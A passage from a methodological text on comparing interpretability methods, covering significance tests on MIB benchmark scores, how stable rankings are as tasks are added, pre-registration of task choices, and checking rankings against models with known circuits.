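EAP-IG-inputs leads on all four tasks, the best possible result, but the sign test still gives a p-value of 0.125. Counting ARC Easy and ARC Challenge as separate tasks gives five wins out of five and a p-value of 0.063. A paired *t*-test on the four averages gives a p-value of 0.09.

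How much the grouping matters depends on ρ, the correlation between leads in columns that share a task. For a mean over *n* columns, with *m_j* columns from task *j*, the effective number of independent columns is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \left(\frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{n} - 1\right)\rho}.$$

For MIB, the sum of squares is 16 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 35. The eleven columns are equivalent to 7.1 independent columns if ρ is 0.25, 5.3 if ρ is 0.5, and 3.5 if ρ is 1.

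MIB's scores provide no evidence that ρ is above zero for this pair of methods. The lead differs more between models on the same task than between tasks. On IOI, it ranges from 0.00 for Qwen to 1.13 for Gemma. But with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for ρ extends up to about 0.6. Treating the columns as independent might be harmless here, but there is too little data to establish this.

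The usual check is to merge the related columns and repeat the test. In *fNIRSAtlas*, Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026) compared ten classifiers of brain activity, measured by near-infrared light reflected from the scalp, on 23 tasks. Some tasks came from the same data collection, so they repeated their tests with one average for each of the 19 collections. This changed two of the 45 pairwise verdicts for classifiers tested on new people, and none for classifiers trained and tested on the same person. The check would be harsher for MIB, because merging reduces its eleven columns to four.

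### The Friedman test and the critical difference

Testing every pair is one approach. Many machine-learning papers instead follow a procedure that Janez Demšar recommended in 2006 for comparing classifiers on many datasets. It begins with the *Friedman test*, which asks whether the methods differ at all. Rank the *k* methods on each of *T* tasks and let *R_j* be the mean rank of method *j*. The test statistic is

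$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12T}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

If all methods were equally good, every mean rank would be near (*k* + 1)/2 and the statistic would be small. A large value means some methods rank consistently higher than others.

If the Friedman test is significant, the *Nemenyi test* looks for the pairs responsible. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the *critical difference*,

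$$CD = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6T}},$$

where *q* allows for the number of pairs. For six methods at the 5% level, *q* is 2.85. The critical difference is then 3.77 ranks with four tasks and 2.27 with eleven.

Here are the mean ranks on CPR, first from MIB's four task averages and then from its eleven columns:

| Method | Four tasks | Eleven columns |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.25 | 1.45 |
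| EAP-IG-activations | 2.75 | 2.64 |
| EAP (CF) | 3.25 | 3.45 |
| NAP-IG (CF) | 3.25 | 3.64 |
| NAP (CF) | 5.00 | 5.09 |
| EAP (mean) | 5.50 | 4.73 |

On the four tasks, the Friedman statistic is 13.7, with a p-value of about 0.02, so the methods seem to differ. The Nemenyi test separates only one of the 15 pairs, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP (mean). EAP-IG-inputs and NAP differ by 3.75 in mean rank, just below the critical difference. Treating the eleven columns as independent tasks would separate three pairs, but no two of the top four methods from each other.

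The Nemenyi test needs many tasks to separate methods with adjacent ranks. If every task ranked the six methods in the same order, adjacent methods would have mean ranks one place apart, and the test would need about 57 tasks (2.85² × 7) to reach a critical difference of one place. With ten such tasks, the critical difference is 2.38, so the test would separate only the six pairs at least three places apart. Sign tests on the same ten tasks would separate all 15 pairs, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

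A non-significant Nemenyi result is therefore weak evidence that methods are equally good. da Costa and Modenesi compared their four architectures on ten tasks from different fields, including molecules, social networks and finance. The best and worst mean ranks were 2.10 and 2.90, a gap of 0.80, well below the critical difference of 1.48. They conclude that the differences between standard architectures disappear at typical sample sizes. But a gap of 0.80 would only reach the critical difference with about 35 tasks, so ten were too few to show whether a gap of this size is real.

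### The other methods in the pool

The Nemenyi test has another weakness: its verdict on two methods depends on which other methods are in the table. EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations show how much this can matter. The same eleven columns give these results, with the columns treated as independent and no correction for multiple tests:

| Methods in the ranking | Gap in mean rank | Standard error if all are equal | Two-sided p-value |
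|---|---|---|---|
| Only these two | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.016 |
| All six | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

Neither method's scores changed. The gap grew because other methods sometimes rank between the two, but the standard error grew more. The formula assumes that each method is equally likely to land in any of the six places. These two methods are closely related and usually rank near each other, so their gap varies less than the formula predicts.

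Benavoli and colleagues made this criticism of mean-rank tests in 2016. They recommended comparing each pair of methods using only that pair's scores, with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test. Da Costa and Modenesi follow them in using the Wilcoxon test as the default for small samples. With paired tests, other methods can affect a pair's result only through the correction for the number of comparisons, which a researcher can fix in advance by listing the pairs to test.

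Paired tests with Holm's correction are usually the better choice for interpretability tables, which often have few tasks and several variants of one method. The Friedman test is still useful as a single check for any consistent differences among the methods.

### How stability grows with the number of tasks

Three benchmarks published in 2026 measured how quickly a ranking stabilizes as tasks are added. None of them concerns interpretability, so their figures don't transfer to circuits or SAEs, but they can show the shape of the relationship between the number of tasks and a ranking's stability.

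Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, used 29 datasets to test models that recognise people's activities from wearable sensors. They drew two non-overlapping sets of datasets, ranked 17 models on each, and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings, repeating this 2,000 times for each set size. They left out the two weakest models, whose inclusion would have raised the agreement.

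| Datasets in each set | Median tau | Pairs of models that swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 19% |
| 14 | 0.68 | 16% |

Even with 14 datasets on each side, about one in six pairs of models changed order, partly because eight of the models have average scores within 2.5 points of the best. Noise may also contribute, since each configuration had only one random seed, although every score averages several models trained on different groups of people.

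*STRABLE* ran the same test on its much larger collection. Rankings from two separate sets of 54 tables had an average tau of about 0.86, so about 7% of pairs swapped. By extrapolation, rankings from two benchmarks of 108 tables each would agree at about 0.90, and the ranking from one such benchmark would agree with the ranking over the whole population at about 0.93. Agreement with the population is higher because only one of the two rankings contains sampling error.

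When there are many methods, the expected disagreement between two benchmarks, 1 − tau, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*, which fits these figures. Halving it therefore takes four times as many tasks. Two benchmarks mostly disagree about pairs of methods whose true difference is no larger than the noise, and both the noise and the share of pairs that close together shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*. Going from 54 tables to 108 should reduce the disagreement from 0.14 to 0.10, as *STRABLE* projects. The activity models would need about 140 datasets to reach a tau of 0.90, and perhaps more, because their disagreement has so far fallen a little more slowly than the rule predicts.

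Mäkelä and Ruotsalo compared small sets of tasks with their full set of 22. With five tasks, the median rank correlation was 0.92, but 95% of the values ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Those five tasks are also in the full set, which inflates the agreement. Their count of significant differences doesn't have this problem. The Nemenyi test found significant differences in a median of 2 of the 45 pairs with five tasks and 15 pairs with all 22. They also varied how many times they repeated cross-validation with new random splits. Repetitions beyond three added little, while extra tasks still helped. On all 22 tasks, the average number of significant pairs rose from 11.6 with one repetition to 14.7 with three and 15 with five.

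A few well-chosen tasks can sometimes reproduce the ranking from a large benchmark. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) selected datasets by their features, without using any model's scores. One of their strategies starts with an unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. On a benchmark of 112 time-series datasets, their best strategy needed only five datasets to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the full one. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, selection was barely better than picking at random. The 0.95 correlation measures how well five datasets predict the ranking on the other 107. Five tasks are still too few for a significant sign test, and showing that they predicted the ranking required running all 112.

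### When more tasks do not help

Adding tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 22 AI agent benchmarks, in which a language model uses tools to complete a job. The score also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to its tools, and some scaffolds suit some models better than others.

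They define reliability as the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. With *n_t* tasks and *n_a* scaffolds, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{M\times\text{task}}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{M\times\text{scaffold}}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_t\,n_a}}.$$

The first term in the denominator is the variance between models. The others are the variance in the models' relative performance across tasks, the same variance across scaffolds, and the remaining variance. As the number of tasks grows, the task term and the last term shrink toward zero, but the scaffold term stays the same. If the variance in the scaffold term equals the variance between models, a benchmark with two scaffolds can't exceed a reliability of 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks it has.

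Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed model and scaffold combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. The size of the scaffold effect is uncertain because most of the benchmarks they describe in detail have only two or three scaffolds.

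In circuit discovery, the language model under study plays a similar role to the scaffold. A method's lead may depend on whether it is tested on GPT-2 or Gemma, as the IOI column shows for the two EAP-IG methods. Adding a hundred tasks on GPT-2 would provide little evidence about how the methods rank on other models. The variance formula therefore needs another term, the variance between models divided by the number of models, and MIB has only four main models.

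The variety of tasks also matters. Hardy and colleagues project that drawing a fixed number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 for a ranking meant to cover varied agent work. By the same reasoning, twenty different behaviours should support a general claim about circuit discovery better than twenty variations on IOI, though they would have no such advantage for a claim about IOI alone.

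### Testing an interpretability suite

MIB is just large enough for a toy version of the test with separate sets. Its four tasks can form two pairs in three ways. Ranking the six methods by the average of each pair's task scores gives these results:

| Division of the tasks | Tau, CPR | Same winner? | Tau, CMD | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and arithmetic, MCQA and ARC | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | No |
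| IOI and MCQA, arithmetic and ARC | 0.73 | Yes | 0.60 | No |
| IOI and ARC, arithmetic and MCQA | 0.73 | Yes | 0.60 | No |

On CPR, EAP-IG-inputs comes first in every half. On CMD, the order of the top three methods reverses between the two halves of every split, although tau is still 0.60 because the bottom three keep the same ranks. Some of those CMD differences are smaller than the rounding in the published scores. Splitting the tasks in half also exaggerates the instability of near-ties, because if two methods have the same average over all four tasks, a lead on one half must be matched by an equal deficit on the other.

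A proper test needs a suite with many more tasks. The best candidate is sae-probes, which scores SAEs on 113 classification datasets and had little scoring noise in the SAEBench audit. The procedure is:

1. Save every SAE's score on every dataset, not just its average over the 113.
2. If the claim is about architectures, train each one with several seeds and average the scores within each dataset.
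3. Remove controls and any SAEs that everyone knows are poor. Keep at least ten if possible, because with four SAEs tau can take only seven values.
4. Put datasets that share a source or a template into one group, and never split a group between the two sets.
5. Draw two sets of *k* datasets with none in common. Rank the SAEs by mean score on each set, compute tau, and note whether the same SAE comes first.
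6. Repeat this 2,000 times for several values of *k*, up to 56, the most that 113 datasets allow.
7. Report the median tau, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of draws with the same winner for each *k*.

The calculation needs no new training if the scores already exist, and it runs in minutes on a laptop. All 2,000 draws come from the same 113 datasets, so more draws make the curve smoother but add no evidence about other datasets.

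Suppose the median tau at *k* = 56 is 0.80. By the 1/√*T* rule, the rankings from two suites of 113 datasets each would have a tau of about 0.86, and the full suite's ranking would have a tau of about 0.90 with the population ranking. If the median is much lower, ranking the SAEs twice on the same datasets with different seeds will show how much of the disagreement is seed noise.

Random sets can only show whether a ranking holds for more datasets from the same mixture. *STRABLE* compared rankings from the third of its tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most. Tau between the two rankings was 0.09, whereas it should be about 0.83 for random sets of that size. A researcher with sae-probes scores could similarly compare rankings from datasets about grammar and datasets about facts, using random sets of equal size to estimate how much disagreement to expect from chance.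 All 113 sae-probes datasets test classification, so even perfect agreement among them would not show which SAE is best for steering.

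## Choosing tasks before seeing results

The calculations so far take the score table as given. But a researcher who chooses its tasks after seeing the scores can make a method look best when it is no better than its rivals. *Pre-registration*, which means publishing the tasks and rules before seeing the results, removes that option.

### How free task choice makes a winner

Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning any task. A researcher runs both on ten tasks and publishes three on which the new method won. That is possible whenever the new method wins at least three of the ten:

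$$P(\text{at least 3 wins in 10}) = 1 - \frac{1+10+45}{1024} = 0.945.$$

If the researcher had named three tasks in advance, the new method would have won all three only 12.5% of the time.

| Tasks published, all won by the new method | Named in advance | Picked from ten | Picked from twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 94.5% | 99.98% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 82.8% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 37.7% | 97.9% |

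Winning six tasks out of six is enough for a significant sign test. A researcher who runs twenty tasks can therefore almost always publish a significant result for a method that is no better than the old one, by reporting only six tasks that it won. Even if the new method is worse and wins only 30% of tasks in the population, the researcher has a 62% chance of finding at least three wins in ten tasks.

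Selection also inflates the size of the lead. If the true average lead is zero and leads on single tasks are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the three largest leads out of ten average about 1.07*s*. With the *s* of 0.17 estimated earlier for MIB's two EAP-IG methods, the apparent lead would be about 0.18.

In real tables, a researcher has less room to change which method wins by choosing columns when one method is clearly ahead. There are 165 ways to pick three of MIB's eleven columns. EAP-IG-inputs has the highest mean CPR in 150 of them, NAP-IG in nine and EAP-IG-activations in six. NAP-IG is only fourth on the full table, but a researcher could put it first by publishing only MCQA on Gemma, MCQA on Llama and ARC Easy on Gemma, where its mean CPR is 1.70, compared with 1.41 for EAP-IG-inputs.

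*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) tried this kind of selection on 66 classification datasets. Gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression on average, but a reporter who chose which datasets to publish could claim the opposite. An inspector who compared the published data with a separate sample would detect the selection with high probability.

Researchers can also select individual examples. *Position*, a 2026 paper on interpretability methods in genomics, reports that the vast majority of studies in that field use one method and show only isolated successes.

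### Choices made without bad intent

Publishing only the winning tasks on purpose is misconduct. But reasonable choices can cause the same bias if a researcher makes them after seeing the data:

- A task gives the new method a strange result, so the researcher looks through its prompts, finds a flaw and drops the task. Nobody looks for flaws in the tasks where the method did well.
- The first prompt template gives noisy circuits, so the researcher rewrites it until the circuits look sensible.
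- CPR and CMD disagree, and the researcher decides that the one favouring the new method is closer to what users need.
- The researcher tunes the new method for weeks but runs the baseline with its default settings.

One way to spot a choice influenced by the results is to ask whether the researcher would have made it if the scores had gone the other way. Honest intentions do not lower the false-positive rate, but they make the problem easier to fix, because an honest researcher mainly needs a written plan. Stopping a dishonest researcher requires tasks or data that somebody else controls.

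Unequal tuning alone can make one method rank above another. Suppose two methods are equally good and each new setting changes the score at random. If a researcher tries 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, the new method will have the best of the 21 scores with probability 20/21, or about 95%. Testing the chosen settings on fresh prompts removes the part of the lead that came from luck. If some settings really are better, the rest of the lead will remain, but it will come from the extra tuning rather than from a better method.

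Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, show how a small detail can decide a comparison. They trained an image classifier with two standard optimisers, Nesterov and AdamW:

| Training algorithm | Test error, standard network | Test error, one layer setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| Nesterov with a gradual start | 3.80% | 3.78% |

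Changing one setting in the network's last block reverses the order of the first two. Raising Nesterov's step size gradually at the start of training restores its lead. The winner therefore also depends on how carefully the researcher sets up the baseline.

Many small choices together can support almost any conclusion. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for outliers, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that all show anchoring and present them as proof that the effect is robust.

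### What to fix in advance

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the usual procedure for preregistering a study. Before running the experiments, researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures. In a *registered report*, reviewers also assess the plan and accept the paper before any results exist.

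For a comparison of interpretability methods, the plan should fix:

- **The task population and the inclusion rule.** Otherwise readers cannot tell a sample of tasks from a selection.
- **The prompts and counterfactuals.** The plan should include the exact text or the program that generates it, because the words that a counterfactual changes affect which components seem important.
- **The score and the aggregation rule.** In MIB's CMD table, the choice between the mean score and the mean rank decides the winner.
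- **The seeds.** The plan should state what they control, how many there are and when to stop adding more. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of neural network training, registered such a stopping rule. Without one, researchers could add seeds until a lead became significant.
- **The tuning budget.** Every method should get the same number of settings, tried on the same tasks.
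- **The exclusions.** *Minibatch persistency* excludes any case where the best learning rate was at the edge of the range tried, since a better one might lie outside it.
- **The treatment of failed runs.**
- **The result that would count as a win**, along with the results that would count as a loss or as inconclusive.

Failed runs are easy to overlook, but how they are scored can change a ranking. AlgoPerf, a competition designed by Dahl and colleagues, ranks training algorithms by how fast they reach a target on several workloads, each a combination of dataset, model and target. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) that in the main division, 33 of 154 combinations of entry and workload missed the target and another five crashed. The official rules gave no credit for either. When the organisers instead calculated average speed as if every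 failed run had finished at the time limit, the entry CASPR Adaptive came third, although it had received credit on only four of eight workloads.

Software can help enforce a plan. The code for *The norm, not the labels* (2026), a comparison of methods for predicting mechanical stress, blocked any run whose configuration differed from the registered one. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, but its authors later found no evidence that it had ever run.

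### A sample registration

This plan compares a new circuit discovery method, B, with EAP-IG-inputs:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | B has a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs on most tasks in the population, for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. |
| Population | All behaviours on the attached list that have a prompt generator and on which both models reach 75% accuracy. The list leaves out MIB's four tasks, because B's developers used them. |
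| Sample | The first 20 tasks, in an order set by a public random number released after the registration date. Tasks that share a template or dataset count as one. |
| Prompts | 1,000 for finding circuits and 1,000 for testing them, from the attached generators. Each counterfactual changes only the words that determine the answer. |
| Score | CPR at MIB's ten circuit sizes. CMD is a secondary score. |
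| Seeds | Three, controlling which prompts the generators produce. Both methods share them. |
| Tuning | 20 settings for each method, tried only on MIB's tasks. |
| Exclusions | Only tasks with a faulty generator, identified before anyone runs either method on them. The next task in the order replaces an excluded one. |
| Failed runs | One restart. A run that fails twice scores 0.25, the CPR of a method whose circuits recover nothing. |
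| Aggregation | Average each method's CPR over models and seeds within each task, then count the tasks on which B is ahead. |
| Result | B wins if it is ahead on at least 15 tasks and loses if it is ahead on 5 or fewer. Anything else is inconclusive. |
| Reporting | Every score, whatever the result, and a dated log of departures from the plan. |

If the two methods were equally good, B would be ahead on 15 or more of the 20 tasks 2.1% of the time and on 5 or fewer equally often, for a total error rate of 4.1%. If B is better on 80% of the tasks in the population, it has an 80% chance of being ahead on at least 15 of the 20. The random number used to select the tasks must be generated after the registration date, because a researcher who chose it could try several and keep the one that gave favourable tasks.

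Writing 20 tasks takes a lot of work but seems feasible, since *MechRL* (2026) trained a program to find circuits on twelve behaviours and tested it on others held out from training.

### The Explanation Multiplicity study

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), the largest pre-registered test of circuit discovery so far, tests whether two analysts using the same model and software would reach the same conclusion if they chose different but defensible settings. The question matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach their decisions.

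Mahale used a *multiverse analysis*, which runs every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results. The study covers one model, GPT-2 Small, and one task, IOI. The plan crossed these choices, with all the options taken from published implementations:

- seven discovery objectives, the quantities used to score connections
- seven ways of replacing activations outside the circuit
- four kinds of altered prompt, used by five of those seven replacement methods
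- two prompt variants
- five seeds, which control prompt sampling
- four metrics for judging a circuit
- three thresholds for how well a circuit must do

The replacement methods and altered prompts give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Multiplying by the other choices gives 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 *specifications*, each a complete set of choices.

One discovery objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale left the error unfixed because the library itself was under test, so 15,840 specifications remained. In 8,279 of them (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim about where in the model the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

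If *n_c* of *N* specifications lead to claim *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Mahale found that *F* was 73.2%, above the registered threshold of 20%. The most common claim, early layers with distributed components, came from 41.1% of specifications. The second most common claim, late layers with sparse components, contradicts the first and came from 28.5%.

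Mahale then held one choice fixed at a time, counting only pairs of specifications that shared it:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement of activations | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Prompt-sampling seed | 73.1% |

No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement. Fixing the metric reduces it most, but that result mainly reflects one of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. Only 0.3% of specifications using comprehensiveness failed to produce a circuit, compared with 63% to 78% for the other three metrics, so comprehensiveness supplies about 77% of the pairs that share a metric.

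Circuit size affects disagreement more than any of the registered choices. Circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and the claims include size. Disagreement falls to 27.1% among circuits of equal size when the claims cover only the layers. The figure for random circuits is 38.2%, so the discovery methods do better than chance.

Different circuits might still carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found when the inputs varied for a fixed task. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits were right on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right. This is good evidence against a shared computation for the larger circuits, but not for the smallest, which barely perform the task. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and these were right about 51% of the time.

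The 73.2% is also not the probability that two real analysts would disagree, because the grid weights every combination equally. Real analysts tend to use popular settings and would probably reject a circuit that performs at chance.

Registration made the study easier to trust. Mahale fixed the thresholds before the main runs and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes. The paper reports that one registered hypothesis, that the circuits would be as stable as random ones, failed. Mahale had seen the uneven failure rates in a small trial before registering, and disclosed this in the plan. A separate log records each departure from the plan, its date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. The paper describes this log but does not reproduce it. Mahale had also registered a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

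### The same design for rankings

Mahale measured the stability of claims about circuits, not of method rankings, which can stay the same while the circuits change. A similar study of rankings would work like this:

1. Register the methods to compare and every choice that does not belong to a method, such as the score, the replacement activations, the rule for assembling a circuit, the prompt template and the prompt sample.
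2. Run all the methods under each combination of choices and rank them.
3. Report how often each method comes first and how often each pair of methods changes order.
4. Repeat step 3 with one choice held fixed at a time.
5. Do all of this separately for each task.

The last step is included because tasks are a sample from a population, not different ways to analyse the same data. If a method fails under some combinations, the registered rule for failed runs should give it a score for them, because dropping those combinations would leave an unbalanced set, as happened with Mahale's metrics.

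Two scores, three kinds of replacement activation, two assembly rules, two templates and five prompt samples would give 120 rankings per task. Suppose EAP-IG-inputs came first in 90 of them and EAP-IG-activations in 30. Two analysts picking combinations at random would name different winners 38% of the time. Researchers should follow Mahale in not computing p-values across the combinations, because the combinations are chosen by design rather than sampled at random.

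MIB's published scores are already enough for a tiny version of this analysis with two specifications, CPR and CMD. The top method differs between them in five of the eleven columns. In the other six, at least one of the two scores has a tie for first place, so they may or may not agree on the top method.

### Private prompts and held-out tasks

There are other ways to limit selection:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
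|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Choosing tasks or rules after seeing results | Results the researcher saw before registering |
| Private test examples | Tuning to particular prompts | Tuning to the task itself |
| Held-out tasks | Tuning to known tasks | Whether the hidden tasks resemble the reader's |
| Multiverse analysis | Reporting only the favourable analysis | Which choices the researcher includes |

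MIB's organisers hide test examples but not tasks, so a team can still spend months adapting a method to IOI.

AlgoPerf's organisers, Dahl and colleagues, came closer to hiding tasks. They designed three variants of each workload, for example with a different activation function. The rules called for drawing one at random after teams had frozen their code. An entry that failed on the variant also lost its credit for the original workload, which gave teams a reason to build algorithms that could handle small changes.

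The first competition used such variants for six of the eight workloads, but they made little difference to the ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated it without the variants, only two entries swapped places. They recommend replacing the six variants with one or two new workloads, because the variants took a great deal of computing and engineering time. They also acknowledge that the variants may have discouraged overfitting, which the recalculation cannot show.

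This is weak evidence against held-out tasks in interpretability, because AlgoPerf's variants were small changes to public workloads and teams knew all three possibilities in advance. A circuit discovery benchmark could hide entire behaviours, which would be a much harder test. Its operators would have to keep writing new hidden tasks, because each one becomes less useful as teams learn from repeated submissions.

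### Pre-registration trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes a format in which authors submit a protocol without results, reviewers judge the question and the design, and authors run the experiments after acceptance.

The 2020 workshop produced 23 papers with results, collected in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. For 2021, the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* lists only three papers with results. One of the other seven proposals, IteROAR, was a plan to evaluate feature-importance methods. Results from some of the seven may have appeared elsewhere, but acceptance did not ensure that they would appear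 in the workshop's own proceedings.

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) watched six PhD students use a registration form while building models to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The form has two stages. Researchers fix the question, data and metrics before training, then record the finished model and any changes before the final test.

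The form prevented some choices based on results. One student registered a way to fill in missing answers and later preferred another, but kept to the plan. Several others had to be reminded to commit to a single approach before training. Half of those asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing described steps that involved going back to the test data, which would bias the final score unless they reported it. Filling in the form had not taught them why the test data should be used only once.

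Registered interpretability studies can also produce unwelcome results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features in Gemma, reports the opposite of what its author set out to show. Because the analysis was fixed beforehand, readers have less reason to suspect that it was adjusted to produce a surprising result.

None of these trials compares registered research with similar unregistered research. Vaccaro cites evidence from other sciences that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration reducing selective reporting, but the difference could also arise because researchers who choose to register are more careful in general.

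### Objections to registration

Registration needs to cover only the final comparison, so researchers can try a method first, which is often the only way to learn what it is good for. A team can explore freely on MIB, then register a test on new tasks. It can also add unplanned analyses if it labels them as such. Mahale added such analyses to a registered comparison that looked clear when all circuit sizes were pooled but failed its threshold at six of the ten sizes. The main drawback is that exploration uses up tasks, because tasks that guided a method's design can't then test it fairly.

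Familiar tasks are a more serious problem. Researchers who have worked on IOI for years already know roughly which methods do well on it, so registering another IOI comparison does little to prevent selection. A date stamp shows only that the plan is older than the paper. Researchers could have run the experiment before writing the plan, since a computational experiment can finish in an afternoon and leave no public trace. Researchers who use Vaccaro's registration form are asked to disclose which models and prompts they tried beforehand, but this depends on their honesty. Drawing new tasks after registration, as in the sample plan, gives stronger protection.

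Registering tasks also does not make them representative. If researchers had registered MIB's four tasks, the benchmark lottery would remain, because those tasks might still happen to suit one method. Selecting datasets by their features can help, and researchers could register the selection rule. Gusev and Zaytsev found that this kind of selection also beat random selection on a benchmark of 57 language tasks. But the rule preserves only the ranking on the full collection, so a collection of mostly IOI variations would still give a ranking for tasks like IOI.

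A plan does little good if nobody compares it with the paper. *RegCheck* (2026), which introduces a tool for such comparisons, argues that the effort they take seriously undermines registration in practice. A reviewer can check a plan in a few minutes if it fits in a short table and gives a numerical rule for deciding which method wins.

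## When a stable ranking is wrong

More seeds, more tasks and a registered plan help show whether a ranking would replicate, but not whether the score behind it measures the right thing.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks circuit discovery methods by how few connections their circuits have, and each method always returns circuits of its own fixed size. The ranking would be the same for every seed, prompt sample and task, so Kendall's tau between any two tasks would be 1 and every rank interval would contain a single rank. But a method that always returned one arbitrary connection would come first.

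*Repeatability* means getting the same order again. *Validity* means that the order reflects how well the methods recover what they should recover. Poor repeatability limits validity. The ceiling on agreement between two tasks also applies when the correct order takes the place of the second task. Since the correct order always agrees with itself,

$$E[\tau_{\text{truth}}] \le \sqrt{E[\tau_{\text{rerun}}]}.$$

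If independent reruns agree at an average tau of 0.36, their average tau with the correct order can't exceed 0.60. Perfect repeatability sets no useful limit, because a ranking that never changes could match the correct order or reverse it. To measure validity directly, researchers need a testbed with a right answer they built in.

### A model with a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made such a testbed for circuit discovery. It contains 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a task through a circuit chosen in advance. The training works like this:

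1. Write the task as a short algorithm and assign each step to a part of the transformer.
2. Run both on one input, but replace the result of one step with its value from a second input. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the algorithm's.
3. Make the same kind of replacement in a part of the transformer that has no assigned step. Penalise any change in the output.
4. Penalise wrong answers on ordinary inputs too.

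The third step was new. When Gupta and colleagues left it out, parts outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so the "known" circuit was incomplete.

Mueller and colleagues trained a model in this way for MIB. It has six layers with four attention heads each and performs a simplified version of IOI. Its circuit finds the name that appears twice, passes this information on, and raises the scores of all the other names.

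Because the right connections are known, MIB scores methods on this model by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true connections above an importance cut-off against the share of false ones above it, as the cut-off falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true connection has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen false one. If a method ranks two true connections (T) and three false ones (F) in the order T, F, T, F, F, five of the six true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect method scores 1, and random scores average 0.5.

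### Two orders for the same six methods

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Place | Mean CMD, eleven columns | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 1 | 0.095 | 3 |
| EAP (mean) | 0.78 | 2 | 0.191 | 4 |
| EAP (CF) | 0.73 | 3 | 0.075 | 2 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 4 | 0.068 | 1 |
| NAP-IG (CF) | 0.62 | 5 | 0.320 | 5 |
| NAP (CF) | 0.30 | 6 | 0.394 | 6 |

The two orders agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so tau is 5/15, or 0.33. Nine of those ten pairs include NAP or NAP-IG, the two methods that score neurons instead of connections and come last in both columns. Among the other four methods, five of the six pairs are reversed.

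The CMD order is repeatable, at least when only the test prompts change. Average scores on MIB's private test set put all six methods in the same order as those on the public set, a tau of 1, although second and third place are only 0.002 apart on the private set, so rounding could have decided their order. Checking the ranking on new prompts would therefore not have revealed a problem.

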